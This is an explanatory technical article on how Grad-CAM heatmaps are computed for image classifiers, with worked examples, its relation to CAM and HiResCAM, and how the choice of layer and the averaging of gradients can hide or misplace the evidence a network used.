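# Grad-CAM's dependence on the final convolutional layer and class-specific gradients, and what it misses in complex data

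## How a Grad-CAM heatmap is computed

Gradient-weighted Class Activation Mapping (Grad-CAM) is a method for explaining one decision of an image-recognition network. Given a photograph and a class, such as "tiger cat", it overlays the photograph with a coarse coloured heatmap that is brightest over the regions that raised the network's score for that class. *Grad-CAM* (2016), by Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, introduced the method. It works on an existing network without retraining or rebuilding it, and takes about as much computation as running the network once forwards and part of the way back.

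Grad-CAM is close to a default in medical imaging. In *Explainable artificial intelligence in dental imaging*, Al-Hammad, Khatatbeh and colleagues (2026) counted 76 uses of an explanation method across 61 dental studies, and Grad-CAM accounted for 36 of those uses. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) for 3D Medical Imaging*, a review of volumetric scans, found Grad-CAM or a related method in 21 of 32 studies.

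The Grad-CAM computation is short enough to do by hand on a small example. Working through it shows what information each step discards.

### Channels, cells, logits and gradients

A convolutional neural network takes an image as a grid of numbers and passes it through a stack of layers. A convolutional layer slides filters, which are small blocks of weights, often 3×3, across the grid. At each position, the layer multiplies the numbers under the filter by the weights and adds up the products. The sum is high where the patch resembles the filter's pattern and low elsewhere. Each filter therefore produces a new grid, called a feature map or channel, that records where its pattern occurs and how strongly.

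A layer has many filters, each of which produces one channel and spans all the channels of the layer before it. A "3×3" filter on a red-green-blue image therefore has 27 weights (Birchfield, 2026, *Introduction to Computer Vision*). The filters learn their patterns in training, and these tend to be edges and blobs in the first layer and something more like object parts in the deep ones.

Each number in a channel occupies one cell of a grid, and each cell corresponds to a patch of the original image. Cells in deeper layers cover larger patches because pooling layers between the convolutions shrink the grid, typically by keeping only the largest value in each 2×2 window. VGG-16, a 2014 network common in this literature, reduces a 224×224 image to a 14×14 grid by its last convolutional layer. That layer has 512 channels of 196 cells each, or about 100,000 numbers.

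The part of the network after the chosen layer, called the head, turns those numbers into one raw score per class, the logit. A logit can be any number, positive or negative. A final step, the softmax, converts the logits into probabilities that add up to one.

The last quantity Grad-CAM needs is the gradient. If raising the value in one cell of one channel by 0.01 raises the "tiger cat" logit by 0.02, the gradient of the logit at that cell is 2. If the logit falls instead, the gradient is negative. Backpropagation, which is also used in training, computes the gradient for every cell of every channel in a single backward pass. The gradient describes the effect of small changes from the values the current image produces, and a large change to the same cell can have quite a different effect.

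### Class Activation Mapping, the restricted ancestor

Grad-CAM generalises an older method, Class Activation Mapping (CAM). In *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015) worked with networks that have an unusually simple head. The head averages each channel of the last convolutional layer over all cells, a step known as global average pooling, and feeds those averages to one linear layer. That layer has one weight for each channel-class pair.

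Write $A^k_{ij}$ for the value of channel $k$ at cell $(i,j)$, $Z$ for the number of cells, and $w^c_k$ for the weight that links channel $k$ to class $c$. The logit is

$$y^c=\sum_k w^c_k\,\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}A^k_{ij}=\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\Big(\sum_k w^c_k A^k_{ij}\Big).$$

The two sums can change places. The quantity in brackets on the right has one value per cell, so it forms a grid, called the class activation map, whose cells average to the logit. (Zhou and colleagues write the pooling step as a plain sum, without the $1/Z$, so in their notation the cells add up to the logit. They also set the linear layer's constant term to zero, so the map accounts for the whole logit.) Enlarging the grid to the size of the image produces a heatmap. For this kind of network, the map breaks down the class score exactly by position in the last convolutional layer.

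Class activation mapping (CAM) needs a network head in which a single weight joins each channel to each class. AlexNet and VGG, two of the standard networks of the time, end in several fully connected layers that mix all cells of all channels, so they have no such weight. Zhou and colleagues had to replace those layers with a new convolutional layer, pooling and a linear layer, then fine-tune the result on the 1.3 million labelled training photographs in ImageNet, a standard image collection.

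They put the typical loss at 1–2% of classification performance. Some of their own figures are worse: top-1 error, the share of images whose highest-scoring class is wrong, rose from 31.2% to 33.4% for VGG and from 42.6% to 51.1% for AlexNet, though two extra convolutional layers brought AlexNet back to 44.9%. The map also explains only the rebuilt network, so the original network remains unexplained. Networks that write captions or answer questions about a picture do not fit the required architecture.

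### The procedure, step by step

Grad-CAM keeps CAM's weighted sum of channels but computes the weights from gradients, which are available whatever the head's architecture.

1. Run the image through the network and store the channels $A^k$ of one convolutional layer, usually the last.
2. Pick a class $c$. The predicted class is the common choice, but any class will do, and so will any other output with a gradient, such as the log-probability of a caption.
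3. Backpropagate from the logit $y^c$, before the softmax, to the stored layer. This gives $\partial y^c/\partial A^k_{ij}$ for every cell of every channel.
4. Average the gradients of each channel over its cells to get one channel weight:

$$\alpha^c_k=\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}.$$

5. Multiply each channel by its weight, add the channels up, and set negative cells to zero. The last operation is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU:

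$$L^c=\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k\alpha^c_k A^k\Big).$$

6. Rescale the map so that its values lie between 0 and 1.
7. Enlarge it to the size of the image by interpolating between cells, and colour it in.

For VGG-16, steps 4 and 5 reduce 100,000 activations and as many gradients to 196 numbers. The smooth blobs in a published heatmap come from step 7, which increases the number of pixels without adding information.

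Step 4 contains the main assumption. A short companion paper by Selvaraju, Das and colleagues (2016), also titled *Grad-CAM*, describes the channel weight as a "partial linearization" of the network downstream of the chosen layer. In plainer terms, the method treats the head as if it had one fixed slope per channel, the same at every position. Step 5 rests on a decision about what an explanation is for: the authors wanted only features that push the class score up, and they argue that negative cells probably belong to other objects in the picture. (In their own ablation, object-finding got clearly worse without the ReLU.)

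### A worked example

Take a layer with two channels on a 2×2 grid:

$$A^1=\begin{pmatrix}4&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad A^2=\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\2&2\end{pmatrix}.$$

In this example, channel 1 responds to pointed ears in the top left, and channel 2 responds to striped fur along the bottom. The network has a CAM-type head, which applies global average pooling and then a linear layer. The layer's weights for "tiger cat" are 1 for channel 1 and 0.5 for channel 2. Both channels have a mean of 1, so the logit is $1\times1+0.5\times1=1.5$.

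Now the gradients. Adding 1 to any cell of channel 1 raises that channel's mean by a quarter and hence the logit by 0.25. It makes no difference which cell. For channel 2 the same step raises the logit by $0.5/4=0.125$. Averaging four equal numbers changes nothing, so the channel weights are 0.25 and 0.125, and the map is

$$0.25\,A^1+0.125\,A^2=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0.25&0.25\end{pmatrix}.$$

No cell is negative, so the ReLU changes nothing, and the largest cell is already 1. The cells add up to 1.5, which is the logit. Two thirds of the score came from the ears and one third from the fur, split over two cells.

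CAM on the same network uses the linear weights directly and gives $1\times A^1+0.5\times A^2$, a map with 4 in the top left and 1 in each bottom cell. This is Grad-CAM's map multiplied by the number of cells, which is four. After rescaling to a maximum of 1, the two maps are identical.

A second class, "boxer" (the dog), has linear weights of −0.5 and 1. Its logit is 0.5 and its channel weights are −0.125 and 0.25. The weighted sum is −0.5 in the top-left cell and 0.5 in each bottom cell. The ReLU sets the top-left value to zero, and rescaling turns the bottom row into ones. The activations are the same as before, so the choice of class affects the heatmap only through the channel weights.

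### Why Grad-CAM equals CAM in such networks

The agreement does not depend on the numbers chosen. In any network with global average pooling and a single linear layer, differentiating the logit with respect to one cell gives

$$\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}=\frac{w^c_k}{Z},$$

with no trace of $i$ or $j$ on the right. The gradient is flat over each channel, its average is the same number, and therefore $\alpha^c_k=w^c_k/Z$. Grad-CAM's weighted sum is CAM's map divided by $Z$, and rescaling removes the constant. The ReLU is the only remaining difference.

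Selvaraju and colleagues say in their main text that the two sets of weights are equal, but their appendix includes the factor of $1/Z$. *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks* (Draelos and Carin, 2020) derives the same flat gradient in showing that HiResCAM, which skips the averaging, also reduces to CAM here.

This result applies to ResNets, the residual networks widely used for image classification since 2015, because they end in global average pooling and one linear layer. A Grad-CAM map of a logit at the last convolutional layer of a standard ResNet is therefore a CAM map with the negative cells set to zero.

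In VGG, by contrast, the fully connected layers treat each position differently, so the gradient varies from cell to cell and Grad-CAM averages unequal values. It still produces a map, but the cells need not add up to the logit, which was the exact property that justified CAM. In *SVD-Fusion CAM*, Shahbodaghkhan, Amirmazlaghani and colleagues (2026) prove that one averaged weight per channel fully reproduces the gradient only when the gradient is the same at every position.

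### Why the last layer, and how well it did

The formula works at any convolutional layer. Deeper layers respond to more meaningful features, such as parts of objects instead of edges, but the fully connected layers after them discard spatial information. Selvaraju and colleagues therefore expected the last convolutional layers to offer "the best compromise between high-level semantics and detailed spatial information". When they compared layers by eye in AlexNet and VGG-16, the maps were worse at layers closer to the input.

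The first tests of Grad-CAM measured how well its heatmaps located objects. The researchers took an off-the-shelf VGG-16, trained on ImageNet labels with no information about where objects were, kept the part of each map above 15% of its maximum, and drew a box around the largest connected piece. Top-1 localisation error, which counts a miss if either the predicted class or the box is wrong, was 56.51%, compared with 57.20% for CAM on a rebuilt VGG-16 and 61.12% for a method based on pixel gradients. When boxes for each method's top five classes were allowed, CAM had the lower error, at 45.14% against Grad-CAM's 46.41%. Grad-CAM therefore located objects about as well as CAM. Its main advantage was that VGG-16 kept its original top-1 classification error of 30.38%, while the rebuilt version had 33.40%.

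The Grad-CAM paper also reports results from a modified pointing game. The usual game scores a hit when the maximum of the map lands inside the annotated object. The modified version used maps for the network's top five classes and also counted a hit when the map for an absent class stayed below a threshold. Grad-CAM scored 70.58%, against 60.30% for c-MWP (contrastive marginal winning probability), which passes probabilities backwards through the network. Because the rules differ, the 70.58% is not comparable with ordinary pointing-game scores in later papers.

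The experiments with people used a hybrid, Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the enlarged heatmap by a pixel-level map from another method, guided backpropagation. Crowd workers who saw pictures containing two kinds of object correctly identified the one being visualised 61.23% of the time with Guided Grad-CAM, compared with 44.44% for guided backpropagation alone. This is decent evidence that Grad-CAM adds class information, but the experiment did not measure how well people do with the plain heatmap.

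The authors also compared heatmaps from four methods with occlusion maps, which they made by sliding a blank patch over each of 2,510 photographs and recording how far the class score changed at each position. The rank correlation with the occlusion maps was 0.254 for Grad-CAM, 0.220 for c-MWP, 0.208 for CAM and 0.168 for guided backpropagation. Grad-CAM's correlation was the highest but still weak. Occlusion is also an imperfect measure because its result depends on the size of the patch. The authors tried six sizes, from 10 to 90 pixels across, and judged 35 to look best.

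### Finding the object and showing what the model used

The boxes and the pointing game measure localisation, or how well a map matches what a person has marked in the image. Of these measurements, only the occlusion test aims to measure faithfulness, which Selvaraju and colleagues define as a visualisation's ability to "accurately explain the function learned by the model". *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a study of breast MRI, uses a stricter definition, under which an explanation should identify every region that substantially influences the output and no others.

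A heatmap that covers the cat in an image may not show what the network used to recognise the cat. Annotators can mark where the object is, but Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues point out that nobody can annotate the evidence a model relied on, because that evidence is internal and may lie outside the marked region. If a network recognises boats mostly by the water around them, a heatmap that correctly highlights the water would fail the pointing game. One that highlights the boat would score perfectly for localisation but mislead the reader about what the network used.

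The original Grad-CAM paper describes a network trained to tell doctors from nurses using pictures from an image search engine. It reached only 82% accuracy on a more balanced test set, and its Grad-CAM maps highlighted faces and hairstyles. In the search results, 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. With a rebalanced training set of the same size, accuracy rose to 90%, and the example maps highlighted white coats and stethoscopes instead. The first maps were useful because they showed the network relying on the wrong features, and the improvement after retraining is some independent evidence that they were right.

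Birchfield ran a cleaner version, in which the right answer was known beforehand. He put a small white square in the top-left corner of every car picture in a training set of cats and cars. The resulting network scored 98.0% on test images with the square and 63.0% without it, so it clearly depended on the square. On the marked images, Grad-CAM's peak always fell inside the square, but it never did for a network trained without the square. The heatmap correctly showed what the first network relied on, even though it was useless for locating the car. When the square was removed, the peak still landed in the empty corner on 92% of images, which is harder to interpret. Birchfield takes this as a sign that the network still depended on that spot, which may be true, but there was no longer a marker there to count as evidence.

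Efforts to improve the maps can also increase localization without increasing faithfulness. In *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues (2026) trained a ResNet-50 to classify three types of brain tumour in 3,064 MRI slices, with and without a penalty for Grad-CAM maps that didn't change to match the image when it was flipped or cropped. The penalty raised the pointing-game score from 27.24% to 36.02%, and the share of the map's total brightness inside the tumour from 11.17% to 18.01%.

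They then measured faithfulness in three ways. Each adds or removes image regions in order of their brightness on the map and records the class probability. One measure improved (0.73 to 0.78), one got worse (0.36 to 0.41, where lower is better), and the third stayed at 0.57. The study used a single random seed, and the penalty changed both the network and its maps, so it is unclear which change affected the scores. The results do show that a better score for locating the tumour doesn't guarantee a better explanation of the model. This matters for this dataset because earlier work showed that a classifier can predict tumour type from parts of the slice that contain no tumour.

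Of the 61 dental studies that Al-Hammad and colleagues reviewed, 56 reported checking whether the highlighted area was anatomically plausible, usually by eye. Six measured localisation formally, and none tested faithfulness.

### The choices that can hide evidence

A finished heatmap carries no record of the decisions behind it. Each of these can remove or displace evidence that the network used:

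- The layer. The map describes what the head did with the features at that layer, and leaves out how earlier layers built those features from pixels.
- The averaging of gradients. If a channel helps the class in one part of the image and hurts it in another, a single channel weight cannot express both.
- The grid. A 14×14 map has 196 values, however smooth it looks after enlargement, and a small lesion may occupy less than one cell.
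- The target score. The gradient of one logit picks up everything that raises that logit, including features that raise the logits of rival classes just as much.
- The ReLU. Regions that counted against the class come out looking the same as regions that did not matter.
- The rescaling. Once every map has a maximum of 1, a class with strong support and a class with hardly any can look equally bright.

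## Choosing the layer: how much of the network the map explains

Picking a layer for Grad-CAM cuts the network in two. The layers up to that point turn pixels into channels, and the head turns channels into class scores. Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2023), in *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations*, write this as

$$f_{\text{full}}=f_{\text{explain}}\circ f_{\text{pre}},$$

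where $f_{\text{pre}}$ runs first and counts as mere preprocessing. The explanation covers only $f_{\text{explain}}$. When Grad-CAM sits at its usual layer, $f_{\text{pre}}$ contains every convolutional layer in the network.

Cutting at the final convolutional layer splits the network very unevenly. VGG-16 has 13 layers with weights before the cut and 3 after it, while ResNet-152 has 151 before and 1 after. A Grad-CAM map of ResNet-152 therefore explains how one linear layer used the averaged channels it received. It explains that step almost perfectly, since Grad-CAM equals CAM there, but it does not explain the other 151 layers.

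Grad-CAM takes the features as given, as the tiger-cat example shows. Channel 1 had the value 4 in its top-left cell, and the map assigned two thirds of the score to that cell. The calculation didn't use the assumption that the channel responds to pointed ears. If the earlier layers had produced the same 4 from a photographer's watermark, the heatmap would have been identical. An ear under the bright patch therefore doesn't show that the network recognised the ear.

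Grad-CAM's gradients also have to come from the classifier that makes the decision. Some researchers discard a network's final layers and fit a separate classifier to its features, such as a support vector machine (SVM), often after compressing the features with principal component analysis (PCA). A map computed from the discarded layers would not explain the new classifier's decisions. Omae and Takahashi (2025), in *Grad-CAM for Visualizing Attention Regions of PCA and SVM Layers*, point out that ordinary Grad-CAM does not apply directly to such a model. They derive the missing gradients by hand, from the SVM's decision score back to the last convolutional layer.

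### What "evidence in earlier layers" can mean

People often object that Grad-CAM ignores evidence in earlier layers. This can refer to three separate problems, and they need different fixes.

One problem with a coarse final layer is the loss of fine spatial detail. For a standard 224×224 image, a 7×7 layer has one cell for each block of 32×32 pixels, while a 56×56 layer has one for each block of 4×4. A hairline crack may raise a channel's value in the 7×7 layer, but the map cannot show where in the block the crack runs. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) notes that shallow layers give sharper maps, but that these are noisy and less specific to the class. Using a finer layer, or several layers together, can help reduce the loss of detail.

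The map also doesn't identify the feature the network responded to. Early layers detect the colour and texture of a patch of striped fur, but by the last layer the patch may survive only as a high value in one channel. The head uses that value and the map includes it, but the map shows only the cell's position. A finer grid would not show whether the network responded to the stripes or to the colour orange. Finding out requires a different experiment, such as changing the colour of the fur and running the network again.

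The last problem is a bypass, a path that carries information to the head without going through the chosen layer. The map is then incomplete even as an explanation of the head. The fix is to hook a different tensor, which means storing the values and gradients at another point in the network during the forward and backward passes.

### How far a deep cell's receptive field spreads

When software enlarges the map, it places each cell's value over the patch of image directly underneath. This makes sense if the cell depends mainly on that patch, but a cell in a deep layer can depend on much more of the image.

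An experiment by Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024), in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, happens to give an exact measure of the possible spread. They modified VGG-16 so that its head could read only the top 5 of the 14 rows of cells in the last convolutional layer. Those 5 rows lie over the top 80 rows of pixels. One might expect the network to be blind to the remaining 144. In fact, only the bottom 54 rows of pixels, or 24% of the image, had no way to influence the output. The other 90 rows could still reach the head through the receptive fields of the cells above them. (Grad-CAM highlighted part of the 54-row strip anyway, because of how it averages gradients.)

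This is an upper limit, because pixels near the edge of a receptive field usually have little influence. *Bigger Isn't Always Better* (2025), a paper on medical image reconstruction, notes that the theoretical receptive field is much larger than the area that matters, and that influence falls off from the centre roughly like a Gaussian curve.

The smallest network in *Bigger Isn't Always Better* has a nominal receptive field of 49×49 pixels, but a much smaller area contributes meaningfully to each output.

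*Context-Guided Semantic Alignment for Feature Fusion Networks* (2026) measured this effective field in ResNet-50 over 5,000 photographs. The field grew from one stage of the network to the next by about the same factor as the spacing between cells. A deep cell's field is therefore about as wide relative to its patch as a shallow cell's, but the patch is far larger, so the error in pixels is larger too.

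In *FAME*, Zhang and Günther (2026) tested individual cells in the 7×7 layer of ResNet-101. They altered the image in up to 500 small steps to push each cell's activations towards zero, then recorded which pixels had changed. In their example photograph of a bear, some cells depended on a compact area such as the head or an ear, while others depended on the whole body and the background. In face-recognition networks, cells in the shallowest model depended on pixels close to their own patches, but cells in the top row of the deeper models depended on the centre of the face.

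Zhang and Günther conclude that CAM-type maps are unreliable in deep networks. That seems too strong, because their evidence is a few pictures, with no measure of how often cells respond to pixels away from their own positions or how far away those pixels are. Their procedure also finds the pixels that most easily suppress a cell, which may not be the ones that activated it. Still, the pictures are a good reason not to read much into the exact edge of a bright region.

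### Paths around the chosen layer

In several common architectures, a script that tries to find "the last convolutional layer" by searching the network for the last convolution will return the wrong tensor.

DenseNet is the clearest case of a final convolution that produces only part of what the head uses. Each layer in a DenseNet block adds a few channels to those it received and passes them all on. In DenseNet-121, the final block starts with 512 channels and each of its 16 layers adds 32, so the head receives $512+16\times32=1{,}024$. The last convolution produces only the final 32, so a map taken there leaves out about 97% of the channels that the head uses. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) hooks the output of the whole block instead.

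The choice of layer can reverse a study's result. *CASE* (Williamson, Ji and Dwyer, 2025) tested whether explanation methods produce different maps for a network's top two classes. A method passed if the median overlap between the brightest 5% of pixels in each map was below 50%. On DenseNet-201, all six methods passed at the last convolution itself, including Grad-CAM ($p<0.0001$). At the normalisation layer that follows the full stack, Grad-CAM failed ($p=1$) and only two of the six methods passed.

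Williamson and colleagues suggest that the last convolution holds unusually selective features, since fewer than 20 of its channels are active for a typical class, compared with several hundred in other networks. But that layer produces only 32 of the 1,920 channels that DenseNet-201's head reads, so it could never have several hundred active. Two maps can also differ without either being right, and a pair of random maps would easily pass the test. It is safer to conclude that the first result describes a small part of the network's evidence.

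A ResNet has a similar problem. Each block computes a correction $F(x)$ and adds it to the block's input $x$, which arrives by a skip connection. The head receives the sum, but the last convolution outputs only the correction. Suppose that, for one channel in one cell, $x=3$ and $F(x)=-1$, so the head receives 2. If the channel weight is 0.5, the correct contribution to the map is $0.5\times2=1$. Addition passes gradients through unchanged, so the weight is the same at the last convolution, but the activation there is −1 and the contribution is −0.5. If no other channels outweigh it, the ReLU sets the cell to zero, and a region that supported the class disappears from the map. (A real ResNet also has a normalisation step between the convolution and the addition, which rescales these numbers.) Hooking the output of the whole block, after the addition, solves this.

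Grad-CAM fails more visibly on vision transformers. A vision transformer cuts the image into patches and represents each as a list of numbers called a token. Many versions add a class token, which collects information from the patches through a series of attention blocks, and the classifier uses only this token. Changing the patch tokens output by the final block therefore cannot change the score. Their gradients are exactly zero, so a Grad-CAM map computed from them is zero everywhere.

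The *cam visualization* documentation for onedl-mmpretrain, an image-classification library, warns users about this and suggests the normalisation layer at the start of the last block, where the patch tokens can still affect the class token through one more round of attention. Cheng et al. (2025) point out that training never shapes the final patch tokens because the classifier ignores them.

Even at the recommended layer, the map leaves out information that the class token collected before the last block. The class token carries this information to the classifier through its own skip connection, but the software drops the token when it arranges the patch tokens into a grid. Swin, a transformer, doesn't have this problem because it averages all its final tokens instead of using a class token, and its last stage works much like a final convolutional layer.

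Object detectors and segmentation networks often have no single last layer to choose. Many detectors use fine grids to detect small objects and coarse grids to detect large ones, so a map from the coarsest grid explains little about a small object detected on a fine one. U-Net, a common design for medical segmentation, sends early high-resolution channels straight across to its later layers, so a map computed at the coarse middle of the network leaves them out.

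| Network | What a poor choice leaves out | Tensor to hook |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | Nothing, at the last convolution | Output of the last convolution, after its ReLU and before pooling |
| ResNet | The skip path, at the last convolution | Output of the last block, after the addition |
| DenseNet-121 | 992 of 1,024 channels, at the last convolution | Output of the whole last dense block |
| Vision transformer with class token | Everything, at the final block's output | First normalisation layer of the last block |
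| Swin | Nothing, at the last stage | Final normalised output of the last stage |
| Detector with several grids | Objects found on other grids | The grid that produced the detection |
| U-Net | Early channels sent across, at the coarse middle | The merged channels near the output, or one map for each path |

For the U-Net row, hooking the merged channels near the output catches every path but leaves a very short head, so the map explains little beyond the final step. Separate maps for each path explain more of the network. pytorch_grad_cam's *XAI Recipes for the HuggingFace Image Classification Models* allows several target layers at once, and the package averages their maps into one.

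### Maps from shallower layers

If the map explains only the head, choosing an earlier layer lengthens the head and so covers more of the network. But when Selvaraju and colleagues compared layers in AlexNet and VGG-16 by eye, the maps got worse towards the input. They attributed this to shallow layers having small receptive fields and responding to local features that matter mainly to the next layer. They compared maps for only one class, "tiger cat", and did not score them.

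In tests on a 200-layer ResNet, using pictures with a cat and a dog, Grad-CAM's maps highlighted the right animal at the last convolutional layer and throughout the last group of blocks. Neighbouring layers within a group gave similar maps. The maps changed most at the downsampling steps between groups, where the grid size changes, and in earlier groups they failed to highlight the right animal. ResNets with 18 and 50 layers gave similar results.

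The jumps probably reflect the architecture. Within a group, each block adds a correction to its input, so the channels keep their identity and most of their values from one block to the next. At a downsampling step, the skip path cannot pass its input through unchanged, and the network mixes the channels afresh. A sudden change in the map at that point does not necessarily mean that the evidence first appeared there.

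In a network without bypasses, the last layer is computed entirely from the layers before it, so the early layers must already contain, in some form, whatever distinguishes the cat from the dog at the end. But Grad-CAM has trouble using the evidence in that form because it has only one weight per channel. An edge channel responds to the outlines of the cat, the dog and the sofa, so Grad-CAM can turn all the edges up or down together but cannot pick out those that belong to the cat.

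### Comparing methods at the same depth

Experiments can test whether a better reading of the early layers is possible, and the results also bear on Grad-CAM's reputation. The original evaluation compared Grad-CAM at the last convolutional layer with methods that trace the score back to the pixels, which is a much harder task. In *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods*, Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2022) proposed a fairer test, multi-layer attribution (ML-Att), which applies every method at the same layers. They began with VGG-11 and ResNet-18, and the 2023 paper extended the test to five more networks.

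The main experiments in the later paper used VGG-19 and ResNet-152. Rao and colleagues selected ImageNet photographs that the network classified with at least 99% confidence and arranged them in 2×2 grids of four different classes. For one of the four classes, they measured the share of the map's positive total that fell on the correct photograph. A perfect map scores 1, and a uniform one scores 0.25. They produced 2,000 maps for each of 12 methods at the input image, a middle layer and the last convolutional layer. In ResNet-152, the middle and last layers were the outputs of whole groups of blocks, which include the skip path.

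Input-times-gradient multiplies each value by its gradient. Integrated gradients is similar but averages the gradient along a path from a blank input to the real one. When applied to pixels, both methods gave noisy maps in which positive values were almost as likely to fall on the wrong photographs as on the right one. They located the right photograph about as well as Grad-CAM when applied at the last convolutional layer instead.

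Grad-CAM, by contrast, localised poorly in all seven networks except when applied near the last layer. At VGG-19's input, the median score for Grad-CAM and similar methods was below 0.25, worse than a uniform map. Much of Grad-CAM's apparent advantage therefore came from the layer people apply it to.

For ResNet-152, the methods had to agree at the last layer. The gradient there is the same at every position in a channel, so input-times-gradient and integrated gradients from a zero baseline reduce to the CAM map, as Grad-CAM does, apart from the treatment of negative values. VGG-19 is more informative because its head treats positions differently, so the methods could have disagreed.

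The grid test can penalize a faithful map. If two of the four photographs show dogs of different breeds, the network may use the second dog's fur as evidence for the first dog's class. A faithful map would then highlight both dogs and lose points for it. Rao and colleagues acknowledge this and suspect that it explains many of the apparent failures.

Their most useful result for the early layers came from blurring the pixel-level maps. On VGG-19, they computed integrated gradients at the input and blurred them with a window 257 pixels wide on a 448-pixel image. The blurred maps located the right photograph better than Grad-CAM at the last layer, and they explained the whole network. They also tended to succeed and fail on the same images as Grad-CAM. The rank correlation between their scores rose from 0.30 without blurring to 0.78 with a 129-pixel window. On ResNet-152 it rose only from 0.16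 to 0.48.

So the evidence is present at the input, and a method that keeps a separate gradient for each position can recover a good part of it, at least in VGG-19. But a blur that wide removes most of the fine detail that is the reason for working at the pixel level. The blur worked less well for input-times-gradient on ResNet-152, where the correlation with Grad-CAM never exceeded 0.18. Rao and colleagues attribute this to batch normalisation, which recentres the values inside the network and scrambles their signs. VGG-19 showed the same weakness when batch normalisation was added, which supports their explanation.

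Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the score backwards using special rules instead of plain gradients, did well at every depth. This may not be stronger evidence that early layers are readable, because the best version of LRP ignores negative contributions on the way back. Rao and colleagues think this version mostly carries the last layer's good localisation down to the pixels. They also built a network with the same outputs as the original, for which this version put nearly all the relevance on regions that could not affect the score.

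The number of layers after the one Grad-CAM uses also complicates comparisons between networks. *How a Model's Architecture and Performance Influences Explainability* (2026) applied Grad-CAM at the last convolutional layer of 90 trained models and reported more faithful explanations for ResNet-50 and ConvNeXt, a newer convolutional design, than for VGG-16. The study attributes this to their more complex architectures, but both also have a much simpler head than VGG-16, with one linear layer instead of three fully connected ones. Grad-CAM therefore had fewer layers to account for in the networks where its explanations were more faithful.

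## Averaging the gradient: evidence cancelled or put in the wrong place

Grad-CAM gives each channel one weight, the mean of its gradient over every cell in the layer. This treats the channel as equally important everywhere in the image, which it may not be. The fully connected layers in VGG's head have a separate weight for each position, so the same channel can raise the class score near the top of the image, have no effect in the middle and lower the score at the bottom. Averaging removes these differences, so Grad-CAM can put evidence in the wrong place or lose it.

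### Two cells are enough to show the problem

If a layer has one channel and two cells, and the head computes the logit as a weighted sum of those cells, the gradient of the logit at each cell is that cell's weight.

Suppose the channel has the value 3 in both cells and the gradients are 2 and 0. The logit is $2\times3+0\times3=6$, all of it from the first cell. The average gradient is 1, so Grad-CAM's map is $[3,3]$, which makes both cells look equally important. If the second cell held 100 instead of 3, the logit would still be 6, but that cell would be much brighter than the first in the map.

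Suppose the activations are $[3,1]$ and the gradients are $[1,-1]$. The logit is $3-1=2$, so the activations provide some evidence for the class. But the average gradient is 0, so the map is empty.

Averaging the gradient can also highlight evidence against the class. With activations $[2,3]$ and gradients $[3,-1]$ in two cells, the logit is $6-3=3$ and the average gradient is 1. The map is therefore $[2,3]$, and the second cell is brightest even though it lowered the logit by 3.

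A real layer has hundreds of channels, and their errors may partly offset each other. But as *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks* describes in general terms, Grad-CAM can only add a brighter or dimmer copy of each channel to the map, with all the signs reversed if the channel's weight is negative. The map therefore cannot show that the head used a channel in one place and ignored it in another.

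A short calculation gives the amount that averaging loses from the total. Write $g_p$ for the gradient and $A_p$ for the activation at cell $p$, with bars for means over the $Z$ cells. For one channel,

$$\sum_p g_pA_p=Z\,\bar g\,\bar A+Z\,\mathrm{cov}(g,A).$$

The left side is what the channel contributes in a head that only weights and adds the channel's cells. The first term on the right is the sum of Grad-CAM's cells. The covariance, which Grad-CAM omits, measures how much the gradient and activation rise and fall together from cell to cell. In the $[3,1]$ example, it accounts for the whole logit. In the $[3,3]$ example, the covariance is zero because the activation is constant, so Grad-CAM gets the total right but puts half of it in the wrong cell.

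### Small patches fade

An early criticism of averaging concerned images with several copies of an object. *Grad-CAM++* (Chattopadhay, Sarkar and colleagues, 2017) describes a hypothetical case with three channels, each responding to a different view of the object, on a grid of 80 cells. The channels are active in 15, 4 and 2 cells. The gradient is 1 in the active cells and 0 elsewhere, so every active cell matters equally to the score.

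Grad-CAM gives these channels weights of 15/80, 4/80 and 2/80. The smallest copy therefore appears about an eighth as bright as the largest, only because it covers fewer cells.

Grad-CAM++ replaces the plain average with a weighted average of the positive gradients, which restores the smaller copies. But it still gives each channel a single weight, so it cannot separate a cell that the head uses from an equally active one that it does not use.

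### Multiplying cell by cell

HiResCAM, short for High-Resolution Class Activation Mapping, leaves out the averaging. It multiplies each activation by the gradient at the same cell and then adds up the channels:

$$L^c_{\text{HiRes}}=\sum_k\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k}\odot A^k,$$

where $\odot$ means multiplication cell by cell. As with Grad-CAM, a ReLU and rescaling usually follow. The cost is also the same, one forward and one backward pass. This is the input-times-gradient calculation from the previous section, applied to a convolutional layer instead of the image.

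In the first example, HiResCAM gives $[6,0]$, which puts the whole logit in the cell that produced it. In the second, it gives $[3,-1]$, or $[3,0]$ after the ReLU.

Draelos and Carin proved that HiResCAM is exact under two conditions: the map comes from the last convolutional layer, and only one fully connected layer follows it. Such a head computes

$$y^c=b^c+\sum_k\sum_{i,j}w^{c,k}_{ij}A^k_{ij},$$

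with a separate weight for every cell of every channel. The gradient at a cell is its weight $w^{c,k}_{ij}$. Multiplying it by the activation gives one of the terms that the head adds up. Before the ReLU, the cells of the map therefore add up to the logit minus the constant $b^c$, which is the same for every image and belongs to no location. Grad-CAM replaces all the weights for a channel with their mean, so the proof does not carry over.

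The guarantee doesn't cover VGG-16, which has three fully connected layers with ReLUs between them. There, the gradient describes only the effect of small changes from the current values. For example, two fully connected layers with a ReLU between them can add two cells and cap the total at 1. If both cells hold 1, a small change to either has no effect, so both gradients are zero and the HiResCAM and Grad-CAM maps are blank, even though setting both cells to zero would reduce the output from 1 to 0.

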